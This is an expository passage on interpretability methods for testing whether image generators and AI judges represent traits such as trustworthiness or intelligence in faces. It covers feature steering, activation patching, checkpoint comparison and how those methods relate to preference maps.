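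To test this further, researchers could strengthen the feature while the network generates a face and ask people whether the result looks more trustworthy. They could also suppress the feature and check whether the points that previously produced trustworthy-looking faces still do. As a control, they would make equally large changes to randomly chosen features. If the feature represents trustworthiness, it should also affect faces that look trustworthy for reasons other than a smile. If it only changes the mouth, the network probably represents smiles, and people supply the connection to trust.

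With an AI judge, the map is direct evidence of the model's choices, but not of the reasons for them. Suppose a model picks faces with glasses as more intelligent. Researchers could record its internal activity as it processes a face with glasses, then copy the part that seems to represent glasses into its processing of the same face without them. If the model then picks the bare face as if it had glasses, that part of the activity probably contributes to the choice. Running the same chain on versions of the model saved before and after its final training could show when the preference arose.

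According to Cherep and colleagues, internal evidence shows what a model can represent but not what it expects. A model may have a clear internal feature for glasses and never use it when judging intelligence. Intervening on that feature can show whether it affects a particular choice, while a map can show how often such choices favour glasses across the whole slider space.
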